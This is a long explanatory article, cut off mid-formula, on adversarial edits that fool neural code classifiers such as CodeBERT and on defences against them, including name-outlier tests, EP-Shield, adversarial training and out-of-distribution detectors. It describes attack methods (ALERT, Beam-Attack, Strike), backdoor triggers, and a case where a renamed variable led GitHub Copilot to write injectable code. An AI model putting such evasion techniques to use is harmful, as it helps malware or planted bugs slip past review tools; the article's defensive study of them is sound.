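# Detecting and removing adversarial edits in source code before a model reads it

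## Adversarial edits to code and where a defence can act

Code models are neural networks that take source code as input. Much of the research on them concerns classification tasks, such as deciding whether a function contains a defect, whether two functions do the same job, or which programmer wrote a file. An adversarial edit is a change to the code that preserves the program's behaviour but makes the model answer wrongly. Renaming a variable or two is often enough. An attacker could use such edits to get malware past a detector or a deliberate bug past a review tool. Researchers have been publishing methods for generating such edits since at least 2019, and defences followed. Some defences act on the code before the model classifies it, while others act on the model's internal representation of the code. They differ considerably in the resources they need and the edits they can catch.

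### How a code model arrives at an answer

The usual test case is CodeBERT, a model from 2020. A tokeniser first cuts the source text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a name that the vocabulary lacks falls apart into several. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, give the example of `index2dict`, which becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. The first layer of the network then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each piece. Further layers transform these vectors one after another and mix in information from the surrounding pieces. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, write the whole thing as a chain of functions, one per layer:

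f(x) = fₙ₋₁( … f₁( f₀(x) ) … )

A layer's output is the model's representation of the code at that point. The last layer converts the representation into a probability for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

This chain handles variable names the same way as keywords and operators. A local variable's name is arbitrary to a compiler but informative to the model, because programmers pick names that describe what the code does, so names correlate with the labels in the training data. A function with variables called `array` and `swapped` probably sorts something, and renaming them doesn't change what it does.

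### Two renamed parameters

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, use a short C function to show how small an adversarial edit can be. The function, `av_fft_init`, takes two integer parameters, `nbits` and `inverse`. It allocates memory for a structure, passes the structure and both parameters to a second initialisation routine, frees the memory if that routine reports an error, and returns the pointer. According to Han and colleagues, the caller can therefore receive a dangling pointer, which is the address of memory that has already been freed. CodeBERT, fine-tuned to detect defects, outputs "Yes" for this function, meaning that it is defective.

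The edit renames `nbits` to `mp3` and `inverse` to `CPUArchState`. Each name occurs twice, once in the function's header and once in the call, so the edit affects only four places in the text. CodeBERT's output then changes to "No".

Both versions do the same thing, so the right answer is the same for both, and one of the model's two answers must be wrong, whether or not the diagnosis of the bug is correct. A defender who had both versions could tell that something was wrong without knowing anything about Fourier transforms. In practice the defender has only the second version, which does contain a clue, because `CPUArchState` is a strange name for a parameter of a transform routine.

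### Why code is an awkward target

Adversarial examples first became well known in image recognition, where they are comparatively easy to make. Pixel brightness is numeric, so an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to notice, each in the direction that most increases the model's error. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, explain that this method does not carry over to code because code is discrete. An attacker cannot move gradually from `array` towards `ttypes` and has to replace one name with the other. The edited program must also still work. Han and colleagues give the example of a C function that no longer compiles after arbitrary character changes garble its type names and punctuation, but does compile when its four identifiers are consistently renamed.

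In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) use these constraints to define an adversarial code example as one that misleads the model, obeys the language's syntax, and gives the same results as the original for the same inputs. The last requirement is the hardest to guarantee. Yefet and colleagues limited themselves to renaming variables and adding unused code because both are safe without analysing the program, whereas reordering statements, for example, is safe only if the statements are independent. In the 2022 study, Yang and colleagues limited even renaming to local variables defined inside the snippet, and used only names that did not already occur there.

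An attacker who can only rename has to leave the rest of the program alone, so the defender knows where to look. But code has no good equivalent of the per-pixel cap that can keep a change to an image too small to notice. One can count the changed names, but a single changed name may be obvious, and five may look ordinary.

### Renaming edits and structural edits

A renaming edit changes identifiers (the names of variables, parameters or functions) consistently wherever they occur. A structural edit changes statements, control flow or layout. Yefet and colleagues made one edit of each kind to a Java function that sorts an array. The model code2vec labelled the original function "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming `array` to `ttypes` changed the label to "contains", at 99.97%. Declaring an unused variable, without changing any existing names, changed it to "escape", at 100%. A defence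 that only checks whether existing names have changed for the worse will miss edits like the second one.

Many structural edits are possible. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language survey in the journal *Acta Automatica Sinica*, lists sixteen common rules for rewriting code into an equivalent form. One is renaming. Others swap the branches of an `if` statement, turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, write `a > b` as `b < a`, or insert code that never runs. Not every rule strictly preserves the program's behaviour, because replacing a `float` with a `double` changes how the program rounds.

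Researchers have nonetheless concentrated on names. Of the seventeen attacks on deployed models in the survey by Pan and colleagues, fourteen use renaming, and four of those use nothing else. But names may not be where the models are weakest. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, report from the literature that code models are most sensitive to structural changes to the syntax. Defences have also concentrated on renaming, and a good result there does not show that a defence works against the other fifteen rules.

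### What the attacker can see

The danger of an attack depends partly on what the attacker must have access to or know. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute which change to the input would shift the answer most. Black-box attackers don't have the weights, and the 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues groups them by what they use instead. Some train a substitute model, find edits that mislead it, and rely on the same edits working against the target. Others query the target and get back its confidence in each answer, which tells them whether a trial edit is helping. A third group gets only the answer. This last setting requires the least access and is therefore the most realistic, though most published query attacks assume that confidence scores are available. The survey's definition of white-box access also includes knowledge of any defence in place, which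 makes a white-box attacker an adaptive one.

The standard measure of harm is the attack success rate, which is the share of the model's correct classifications that the attack changes by editing the input.

Yang and colleagues published the ALERT attack in 2022, and later papers still test against it. Earlier attacks chose replacement names more or less at random. One of them renamed a variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which any reviewer would reject. ALERT considered only names that fit the surrounding code and stayed close in meaning to the original, so in the same function it renamed `buffer` to `queue`. Four programmers rated the naturalness of 100 short snippets on a scale of one to five, and gave ALERT's names an average close to 4 and the random ones about 2. Four raters is a small sample, but the gap is wide and all four rated ALERT's names as more natural.

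The success rates were as follows. GraphCodeBERT is a relative of CodeBERT whose training also covered how data flows between variables.

| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | 53.62% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection (do two functions do the same job?) | 27.79% | 7.96% |
| Authorship attribution | 35.78% | 61.47% |

GraphCodeBERT held up better only in clone detection, although its use of data flow, which does not depend on names, might have been expected to help in every task. The authorship figures come from a test set of just 132 files.

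On vulnerability detection, a yes-or-no task, CodeBERT was right on only 63.76% of the test functions before any attack. The attack removes a little over half of those correct answers, leaving an accuracy of roughly 30%, far worse than random guessing. This is real damage, but the classifier was already weak, and some of its correct answers were presumably close calls.

The same reservation applies with more force to newer figures. When Han and colleagues ran ALERT on defect detection in 2026, it succeeded 46.80% of the time against CodeBERT, 79.11% against GraphCodeBERT and 77.88% against CodeT5, another widely used code model. Against two larger language models for code from 2023, it succeeded 86.54% of the time for StarCoder and 68.74% for CodeLlama. But these two models were more or less guessing even on the unedited functions, where StarCoder's accuracy was 50.14% and CodeLlama's 48.16%,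 so they had little confidence for an attack to reduce. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a large model that was good at the task would resist the attack better.

### Training on the attacks

The obvious response is to show the model adversarial edits during training, with the correct labels attached. In the simplest version the defender runs an attack on the training data, adds the results to the training set, and trains some more. Adversarial training proper repeats this as the model changes. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives the objective, which in slightly fuller notation is

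min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a training snippet, yᵢ its correct label, δᵢ an edit, θ the model's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part searches for the edit that raises the loss most under the current weights. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even with that edit. The search then repeats, because the worst edit may be different for the new weights.

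In 2022 Yang and colleagues tried the simple version, with at most one edited copy per training snippet. The retrained CodeBERT was right on 87.59% of adversarial examples that the original had all got wrong, and the retrained GraphCodeBERT reached 92.32%. But ALERT had found these examples by searching for weaknesses in the old models, and nobody ran a fresh search against the retrained ones, so the scores don't show how well they would resist new attacks. CodeBERT managed only 67.89% on examples from a different search method that drew on the same pool of replacement names, which suggests that the gains may not fully carry over to other attacks.

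The other problem is preparation time. RoPGen, a defence that trains on automatically restyled versions of the code, cut the average success rate of three attacks on CodeBERT's defect detection from 42.43% to 21.77% in tests by Han and colleagues. It took about 39 hours to prepare for defect detection and about 95 for clone detection. Han and colleagues are promoting a competing method and had no reason to present RoPGen favourably, but the hours are plausible for a method that has to generate many variants of every snippet and train on them. RoPGen also requires access to the model's weights, which a team that rents its model through an interface does not have.

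### Five places to step in

Suppose a defect detector receives the edited `av_fft_init`. A defence could act at five points between the text and the detector's answer.

A defence could flag the function and leave it unclassified, either because `CPUArchState` does not fit its surroundings or because the code as a whole is unlike the model's training data. It could rewrite the function, by replacing the suspicious names or reducing the code to a standard form shared by all variants, and classify the result. It could make many copies with randomly altered names, classify each, and take the majority answer, as Han and colleagues' defence ENBECOME does. At a later stage, it could change the representation, so that different vectors for two parameter names no longer switch the model's answer between "Yes" and "No". Or it could change what the model relies on, so that names no longer count as evidence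 for a defect.

Flagging, rewriting and voting work while the model is in use, without changing its weights. Yefet and colleagues call defences that sit in front of a finished model "modular". Such defences suit a team that can query a model but not alter it, although a detector may well need its own training. Changing the representation or the model's reliance on names generally requires retraining, so the defender needs the weights, labelled data and time.

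The defences also add work or errors at different points. A flagged function gets no answer, and somebody has to review it, even if the detector flagged it by mistake. Rewriting can make a correct answer wrong. Voting multiplies the number of times the model has to run. Retraining is done once, and afterwards the model runs as fast as before.

Unlike plain adversarial training, these defences don't rely on collecting finished adversarial examples and hoping that the next attack resembles them. The distinction is less clear for defences that act on the representation. Some of them also train on worst cases, but they create these by shifting the vectors inside the model and never write out an edited program. Pan and colleagues reasonably count such training as a form of adversarial training.

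### Backdoors, and how the surveys sort defences

A backdoor attack can look identical to an adversarial edit in the code. In both, an odd variable name or a piece of code that never runs makes the model give a wrong answer. But a backdoor attacker has tampered with the model's training, typically by adding examples that pair a chosen pattern, the trigger, with a chosen answer. The model then behaves normally until the trigger appears, and the same trigger works across programs. An attacker who uses adversarial edits does not tamper with training. Training on clean data left the model dependent on names, and the attacker has to search for an edit that exploits this dependence, usually starting again for each program.

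The usual defence against backdoors, as Chen and colleagues describe, is to look for outliers in the training data, remove them and retrain the model. This does not help against adversarial edits, because there are no planted training examples to find. Defences that inspect or alter the input might help against both.

Pan and colleagues divide defences for code into four families: adversarial training, backdoor defence, defensive distillation and data detection. Defensive distillation trains a second model on the first model's output probabilities, which makes the second model's answers change less abruptly. All five examples of it in the survey concern malware. Most defences that act on the input would fall under data detection. The survey lists six methods there, but only three target renaming, and one of those three also repairs the code it flags, so "detection" is too narrow a name. The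 families also don't group defences by when they act, and one entry under adversarial training needs no retraining. The 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues is closer to the five places above because it has a separate heading for input denoising, which rewrites an input so that the model classifies it correctly.

Pan and colleagues credit data detection methods with leaving the model unchanged and catching common adversarial examples efficiently. But they also find that these methods depend heavily on which code features the defender chooses to measure, that they generalise poorly, and that an attacker who targets the detector can easily evade it.

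## Finding names that do not fit the code, from word vectors to EP-Shield

The name `CPUArchState` looks out of place in a Fourier transform routine because the surrounding names are unrelated to it. In 2019, Yefet and colleagues tried to detect such names using only the vectors that a code model already stores for names. EP-Shield, published in April 2025, uses a language model to read the code and assess its names. Both defences assume that an attacker's names look unnatural. Many do, but newer attacks are designed to use natural-looking names, and plenty of ordinary code contains unnatural ones.

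### The outlier test of 2019

The model that Yefet and colleagues defended, code2vec, has one vector for each variable name in its vocabulary. They expected an adversarial name to have little to do with the rest of the function, so its vector should lie far from the others. For each local variable z in a snippet c, their test computes a distance:

d(z) = ‖ ( Σ vec(v) ) / |Sym(c)| − vec(z) ‖₂, where the sum runs over every v in Sym(c) except z

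Sym(c) is the set of identifiers and literals (fixed values such as `0` or `true`) in the snippet, vec(v) is the vector of v, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. The fraction is roughly the average vector of the other identifiers and literals in the snippet. It is slightly smaller than the true average because the sum leaves out z but |Sym(c)| includes it. The difference is tiny in a function with many names.

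The test picks only the variable with the largest distance, so the defence never hides more than one. If that distance is above a threshold, which Yefet and colleagues set at 2.7, the defence replaces the name with the model's placeholder for unknown names. Otherwise it passes the snippet on unchanged.

Take the sorting function from earlier, after the attack has renamed `array` to `ttypes`. Suppose it contained only four names, with made-up vectors of two numbers each:

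| Name | Vector | Sum of the other three, divided by 4 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `swapped` | (1, 2) | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.77 |
| `temp` | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.58 |
| `j` | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.25) | 2.30 |
| `ttypes` | (−1, −2) | (1.25, 1.25) | 3.95 |

The largest distance, 3.95, is for `ttypes` and is above the threshold of 2.7, so the defence hides that name. If the attacker finds that `items`, with the vector (1, 0), also changes the model's answer, they can use it instead. The distance for `items` is only 1.27. The largest distance is then 1.60, for `j`, which is below 2.7, so the defence leaves the snippet unchanged. A threshold of 1.5 would be worse, because the defence would hide the harmless `j` and leave `items` in place.

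### How well the outlier test worked

Yefet and colleagues compared the test with several other defences on functions that the undefended code2vec had labelled correctly, so the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 100 with no defence. The last two columns show attack success rates, first for renaming a variable and then for declaring an unused one.

| Defence | Retraining | F1 when not under attack | Renaming | Unused variable |
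|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 94.0% | 77.2% |
| Outlier test | No | 97.9 | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| Hiding all variable names | No | 80.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Hiding all variable names in training too | Yes | 90.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 95.0 | 31.2% | 0.7% |
| One final training pass on adversarial examples only | Yes | 85.1 | 86.4% | 68.9% |
| Vocabulary limited to 10,000 names | Yes | 92.7 | 93.4% | 68.9% |

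The outlier test is a simple rule, but it stopped more renaming attacks than adversarial training did, reduced accuracy less and needed no retraining. It also worked against attacks that add an unused variable without renaming anything, because those attacks depend on the new variable's name and the test checks new variables as well as existing ones.

The outlier test did worse against some attacks than the averages suggest. Yefet and colleagues also ran attacks that aimed for one particular wrong label. When the target was "mergeFrom", the test cut the success rate of renaming from 89.6% to 0.02%, but when the target was "load", the rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.7%. This is probably because the names that push code2vec towards "load" have vectors close to those of ordinary names, as `items` did in the example.

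All these figures are for an attacker who has the model but doesn't know about the test. An attacker who knew about it could compute the same distances and discard any name above the threshold.

### Why natural-looking names get past it

ALERT discards distant names without using any information about the defence. To find replacements for a variable, it hides the name and uses CodeBERT to predict 60 candidates for each occurrence. It then compares each candidate's vector, computed in context, with that of the original name. Yang and colleagues set it to keep the 30 most similar candidates. If the original name was close to its neighbours, these replacements probably are too. This is a prediction rather than a measured result, because CodeBERT's vectors differ from code2vec's and the outlier test predates ALERT.

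Vector distance also doesn't measure whether a name fits what the code does. In one of Yefet and colleagues' own examples, a function counts how often a string occurs in a list. Renaming the list from `array` to `orderedlist` changes code2vec's label from "count" to "sort". The new name would look normal in many functions, and only someone who reads this one can tell that it is misleading, because nothing in the code puts the list in order.

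A more established measure does take the order of the code into account. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) describes how a language model assigns a probability to a snippet by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(c) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Code is natural in this sense if the model gives it a high probability, which means its perplexity is low. The paper's method, KillBadCode, looks for tokens whose removal lowers the perplexity and uses them to find training examples poisoned with a backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found that KillBadCode and most other backdoor defences did not consistently stop triggers that nobody had planted.

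Perplexity is a poor guide to how natural people find renamed variables. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures with human ratings of adversarial code. Perplexity's correlation with the ratings, averaged over three coefficients, was −0.03, which is practically zero. A measure of similarity between the edited and original code reached 0.44, but a defender doesn't have the original. EP-Shield reached 0.68. The comparison included only attacked snippets, so it tests how well each measure ranks adversarial examples but not whether it can separate them from clean code.

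### GPT-4 as a judge of names

EP-Shield grew out of a study in which Mu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the results of four renaming attacks. Two of them, MHM and WIR-Random, pick replacement names at random. The other two are ALERT and Beam-Attack. Beam-Attack, from the 2023 study by Du and colleagues, takes into account the kind of statement a name appears in. The attacks targeted the code models CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART on clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation, in which the model writes a short description of a function.

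GPT-4 received the original and the edited code in its prompt and had to consider how well each new name matched its role in the program and whether an experienced programmer could plausibly have chosen it. It wrote a short analysis and then gave a score from 1 (very unnatural) to 5. It gave a 2 to one example in which the attack had renamed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and a method `copy` to `create`, because `create` clashed with a call to `copyof()`.

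| Attack | Average score | Share scoring 3 or more, by model and task | Attack success, CodeBERT summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 1.16 | 0% to 2.5% | 90.6% |
| WIR-Random | 1.18 | 0.4% to 2.9% | 70.5% |
| ALERT | 1.94 | 4.1% to 30.0% | 39.4% |
| Beam-Attack | 2.33 | 9.8% to 47.0% | 44.7% |

Mu and colleagues' claim that all the attacks produce examples with scores no higher than 2 is very nearly true of the two random attacks but overstated for the others. Beam-Attack's examples for summarisation scored 3 or more 43% to 47% of the time, depending on the model.

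The best argument for checking names is that random names work far better for the attacker, as the last column shows. In vulnerability detection on CodeBERT, MHM succeeded 41.9% of the time and ALERT only 1.7%. A defence that caught only blatantly odd names would still force attackers to use a weaker method.

ALERT's low scores are hard to reconcile with the 2022 user study, in which four programmers gave its names an average close to 4. The judges in both studies saw the original code and used a scale from 1 to 5. Mu and colleagues also had six programmers from outside the team rate the examples. For ALERT, their scores were identical to GPT-4's 49% of the time and within one point 90% of the time, so harsh scoring by GPT-4 alone doesn't explain the low scores.

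The choice of snippets may account for part of the difference. The 2022 raters saw only C functions of up to 200 tokens on which three attacks had all succeeded. Mu and colleagues also attacked much more accurate classifiers. Their CodeBERT was right on 98.9% of vulnerability cases, compared with 63.76% in 2022. An attack may need stranger names to change a confident model's answer. If so, a name check will work best in front of a classifier that is already hard to fool.

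### Training a smaller model to do the same

GPT-4 was too expensive to run on every query. Mu and colleagues put its price at $0.03 per thousand tokens. An ALERT attack in clone detection makes more than 2,000 queries per example, at about 300 tokens each, so screening them all would cost about $18 per example. Another drawback is having to send private code to an outside company.

They therefore trained Qwen2.5-coder-7B, an open model, to imitate GPT-4 in two roles. For the evaluator role, they collected more than 50,000 successful adversarial examples with GPT-4's analyses and scores. For the purifier role, they had GPT-4 rewrite the adversarial code and told it to change only identifiers and keep the code compilable. They then ran the attacked model on each rewrite and dropped the cases where it was still wrong, which left about 46,000.

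In the evaluator role, training maximises the average of

log P( e, s | I, c_o, c_a )

where e is GPT-4's analysis, s its score, I the instructions, c_o the original code and c_a the edited code. A deployed detector never has c_o. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this and change the prompt at that stage so that it contains just one snippet, which means a model that learned to compare two versions now has to judge one by itself. They don't report what share of adversarial examples it catches under those conditions.

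The formula for the purifier also includes the original code, c_o, although the prompt printed in the paper contains only the edited code. If the original had been present during the tests, the purifier could have copied the old names back. The paper's worked example suggests it didn't copy them, because the purified names differ from the original ones.

In use, a snippet passes through EP-Shield as follows:

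1. The evaluator writes an analysis of the names and gives the snippet a score from 1 to 5.
2. If the score is 2 or lower, EP-Shield treats the snippet as attacked. Snippets with higher scores go straight to the code model.
3. The purifier looks for names that don't match what the code does and replaces them, leaving everything else alone.
4. The code model processes the rewritten snippet.

The paper's example is a function named `float4`, with parameters `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, that assembles a floating-point number from four bytes. The attacker renamed the function to `f256` and `d` to `j`, and the code model then described it as calculating "the F256 value of two bits". The purifier renamed the function to `calculateFloat` and the parameters to `byte1` through `byte4`. The new description was "Calculate a float from four bytes", which is better than the model's description of the original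 code.

### The defence success rates

Mu and colleagues claim success rates of about 99% in clone detection, 95% in vulnerability detection and 90% in summarisation. The full results below are averaged over the four attacks, with the rate for fine-tuning on adversarial examples in brackets.

| Task | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 98.8% (89.3%) | 98.2% (20.8%) | 98.6% (89.8%) |
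| Vulnerability detection | 95.9% (92.2%) | 93.4% (88.5%) | 87.2% (87.5%) |
| Summarisation | 91.1% (74.7%) | 89.0% (65.9%) | 89.7% (80.2%) |

The 95% for vulnerability detection is close to the CodeBERT result, while the average over the three models is about 92%. The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 83 points over adversarial fine-tuning. That figure comes from CodeGPT in clone detection, where fine-tuning did far worse than anywhere else in the table, so it is weak evidence of how well EP-Shield works.

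Much of the benefit comes from having any capable language model choose the names. In clone detection, Qwen restored 64% to 81% of the answers before Mu and colleagues trained it, and training added 18 to 34 percentage points.

Mu and colleagues give no formula for defence success. Judging by their description of the purifier, they mean the share of successful adversarial examples for which the code model gives the right answer again after purification. This definition is clear for the two classification tasks. Summarisation has no single right answer, so researchers use BLEU-4, a score based on runs of up to four words that the model's summary shares with a reference summary. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, follow earlier work in counting an attack as successful when the score falls to zero. If Mu and colleagues used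 the reverse of this rule, any summary that scored above zero would count as restored, and 90% would be a much weaker result than it sounds.

The rates also seem to leave out the evaluator. Mu and colleagues describe sending every adversarial example to the purifier, whether or not the evaluator would have flagged it, so the full system would do worse. For Beam-Attack on PLBART summarisation, GPT-4 gave 53% of the examples a 2 or lower, and the purifier's success rate was 89%. If the evaluator flagged the same 53%, and the purifier did equally well on flagged and unflagged code, EP-Shield would repair about 47% of the attacks. The same calculation gives 91% for ALERT on CodeBERT clone detection.

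The training and test data may also overlap. Mu and colleagues trained on half of the examples and tested on the rest. They had attacked the same programs with several methods and on several models, and they don't mention keeping all versions of a program in the same half.

The EP-Shield paper avoids some of this by also testing against RNNS, a renaming attack that contributed nothing to the training data. In vulnerability detection, EP-Shield restored 99.5% of the answers for CodeBERT, 97.3% for CodeGPT and 87.3% for PLBART, which is the basis for the claim of over 85% on unseen attack patterns. The result is strong, but it covers only one attack, which also works by renaming.

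In authorship attribution, a task new to EP-Shield, the rates were between 69% and 77%, still 8 to 12 points higher than with adversarial fine-tuning. The drop makes sense because a programmer's choice of names is part of their style, so conventional names may undo the attack but also erase some of the evidence about who wrote the code.

### Unedited code with poor names

EP-Shield flags some code that nobody has attacked. Mu and colleagues ran the evaluator on 1,000 clean examples from each task's training set. With the threshold at 2, it flagged 6.1% of them in clone detection, 9.5% in summarisation and 3.9% in vulnerability detection. Raising the threshold to 3 would catch more of the subtler attacks but increase these false alarm rates to 15.4%, 16.8% and 7.3%. At 4, the evaluator flags more than 60% of clean code in every task.

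The purifier renames identifiers in a flagged snippet even if the programmer chose them. In the floating-point example it also changed `a`, `b`, `c`, `mant` and `sgn`, which the attacker hadn't touched. That helped the summary, but Mu and colleagues don't report how accurate the code models are on clean code after purification. That accuracy matters even more if a defender skips the evaluator and purifies everything, which would avoid missed attacks but rewrite every input.

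The purifier's new names can also mislead the code model. Suppose the purifier renames a variable `s`, which holds text from a web form, to `safeInput`. A detector that relies on names might then miss a real vulnerability, even if no attacker had edited the code.

### Attacks that use ordinary names

MHM, WIR-Random and some of the attacks by Yefet and colleagues fit the assumption that adversarial names look unnatural. For example, against models that read names letter by letter, Yefet and colleagues' method produced names such as `scsqbhj` and `chzuzb`. ALERT and Beam-Attack fit the assumption less well, and some attacks hardly fit it at all.

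Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, demonstrated an attack on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes code and reads other parts of the project for context. The attacker, a contributor to a Python web project, renames a shared variable from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`. When a colleague later asks Copilot for a search function, it writes code that puts user input into a database query unchecked, which lets an outsider inject commands. With the old name, Copilot wrote a safe version. The vendor has since fixed this particular case. Copilot generates code rather than classifying it, so the result doesn't carry over directly to defect detectors. But `RAW_QUERIES` is a natural name for the variable, so a check for unnatural names would have no basis for flagging it.

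Other attacks don't need new names. Strike, published by Duan and colleagues in September 2026, first has a language model add lines that look like a developer's temporary checks, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements. It renames variables only if these edits all fail, favoring names similar to the old ones. Duan and colleagues report that Strike succeeds more often than ALERT and Beam-Attack, and their human raters found the edited code natural in context. When Strike succeeds in its first stage, EP-Shield has no suspicious names to find, and its purifier may change only names.

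### Honest code with odd names

Programmers also choose bad names when no attacker is involved. Yang and colleagues cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for poor names or other breaches of coding convention. Mu and colleagues took the clean examples in their test from standard research datasets and did not separately test the kinds of code where odd names are normal.

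Generated code is one of these. *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness* (2024) made examples of unnatural code for an experiment by renaming variables to `VAR_i`, where i is a number. Decompilers and code generators often produce names like this. Minifiers, which shrink programs so that web pages load faster, cut most names down to a letter or two. An experienced programmer would have chosen almost none of these names, so EP-Shield would probably flag a whole file of them.

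The outlier test might do better here because it compares names only with one another. If every name in a function is a single letter, none necessarily stands out. The test is more likely to make mistakes on mixed code, such as a function in English with one variable named after a German tax form.

Beginners' code and code with names in other languages fall somewhere in between. A student may call everything `x1`, `x2` and `thing`, and a Polish or Vietnamese programmer may use words that are clear to colleagues but rare in the training data. Unusual names hardly matter for a company that checks its own code, which follows one style guide. They are a much bigger problem for a malware scanner, which receives legitimate minified and machine-generated files every day.

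## Flagging code unlike the training data with COOD and LEO

EP-Shield and the outlier test check names. A broader approach is to check whether the whole input resembles the model's training data. Inputs that don't are called out-of-distribution, and most methods for detecting them come from image recognition. *Deep Learning-Based Out-of-distribution Source Code Data Identification* (Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LEO, which looks for vulnerable code of an unfamiliar kind. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yan, Duong and colleagues, 2025) introduced COOD, which examines code together with its comment. Neither paper tested adversarial edits, which can change a model's answer without making the code look unusual, so the reported detection rates don't measure how well either method catches them.

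### A score and a threshold

An out-of-distribution detector computes one number for each input and compares it with a threshold. If the number falls on the wrong side of it, the system withholds the model's answer or sends the input to a person. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. The detector then flags the other 5%, which is its false alarm rate, or 500 of every 10,000 ordinary functions.

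Two scores are standard, and *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) describes both. The simpler one is the maximum class probability, usually abbreviated to MSP:

MSP(x) = max over c of p(y = c | x)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability a model gives to its most likely class, so a defect detector split 0.55 to 0.45 has an MSP of 0.55. A low MSP suggests that the input is unusual, because models tend to be more confident about inputs they classify correctly than about unfamiliar ones. The defender needs only the model's output probabilities to compute it.

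The other score, the Mahalanobis distance, requires access to the model's internal representation. For each class k, the defender computes the mean μₖ of the training vectors and their covariance matrix Σₖ, which records how widely they spread in each direction. An input with the vector z then gets its distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over k of √( (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) )

The inverse matrix in the middle gives a shift more weight in directions where the training data vary little. If a class has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, moving 1 away from the mean gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 2 in the second. Code with a high distance counts as unusual. Some papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.

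### From images to code

Detecting outliers by distance works well on images. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) reports results for a Mahalanobis detector on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random outlier as more unusual than a random ordinary input, was 0.955 when the outliers were pictures of house numbers and 0.990 when they were photographs from another collection. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

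The Mahalanobis distance did much worse on code. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CodeS*, trained classifiers to recognise which programming exercise a Java or Python program solves, then tried four detectors from other fields. When the programs solved exercises that the classifier had never seen, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.91 and the Mahalanobis distance only 0.53 to 0.71. When the exercises were familiar but the programs used tokens that were uncommon in training, MSP scored 0.64 to 0.83 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.49 to 0.57, which is close to chance.

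These experiments also show that unusual inputs and wrong answers don't always go together. The classifier was 66% accurate on Java programs with unfamiliar tokens and 89% accurate on ordinary ones, but the Mahalanobis distance did not distinguish the two groups. For Python, the detector ODIN separated programs by unfamiliar programmers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.83, although the classifier was equally accurate on both. That score probably overstates ODIN's ability, because ODIN also scored 0.63 on a random split with no real difference to detect.

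The detector tests in *CodeS* used a fairly simple network, and Hu and colleagues found that pre-trained models such as CodeBERT kept more of their accuracy on unfamiliar programs. But confidence has not been a good warning sign in larger models. *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores could identify wrong answers from two seven-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama. In vulnerability detection, plain confidence reached an AUROC of about 0.62 for both models, and three more elaborate scores did no better. Even though nobody had attacked the inputs, the models were often as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

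### How COOD scores a comment and its code

COOD takes a different approach. Programmers often write a comment that describes a function, and in ordinary data the comment and the code match. COOD measures how well they match:

1. GraphCodeBERT processes the comment and the code separately, with the same weights for both. Averaging the last layer's vectors gives one vector for the comment, t, and one for the code, c.
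2. During training, the network receives 64 ordinary pairs at a time. It learns to pick out the right code for each comment and the right comment for each piece of code.
3. In use, the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, sim(t, c). This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A low score counts as unusual.

For comment i, the training loss is

L = − log( exp(sim(tᵢ, cᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(tᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) )

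where the sum covers all the pieces of code in the batch. The loss falls as the right code becomes more similar to the comment than the other 63 pieces are. The constant τ is 0.07, which makes small differences matter, because a lead of 0.07 in similarity multiplies the odds of picking the right code by about 2.7. A matching term does the same for each piece of code, and training minimises the average of all these terms.

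A second version, COOD+, also trains on a few outliers. Yan and colleagues replaced 4% of the training pairs with outliers, 1% for each of four kinds. They also changed the loss. For an ordinary piece of code cᵢ, COOD+ is penalised by 

max(0, 0.2 − sim(tᵢ, cᵢ) + sim(tⱼ, cᵢ))

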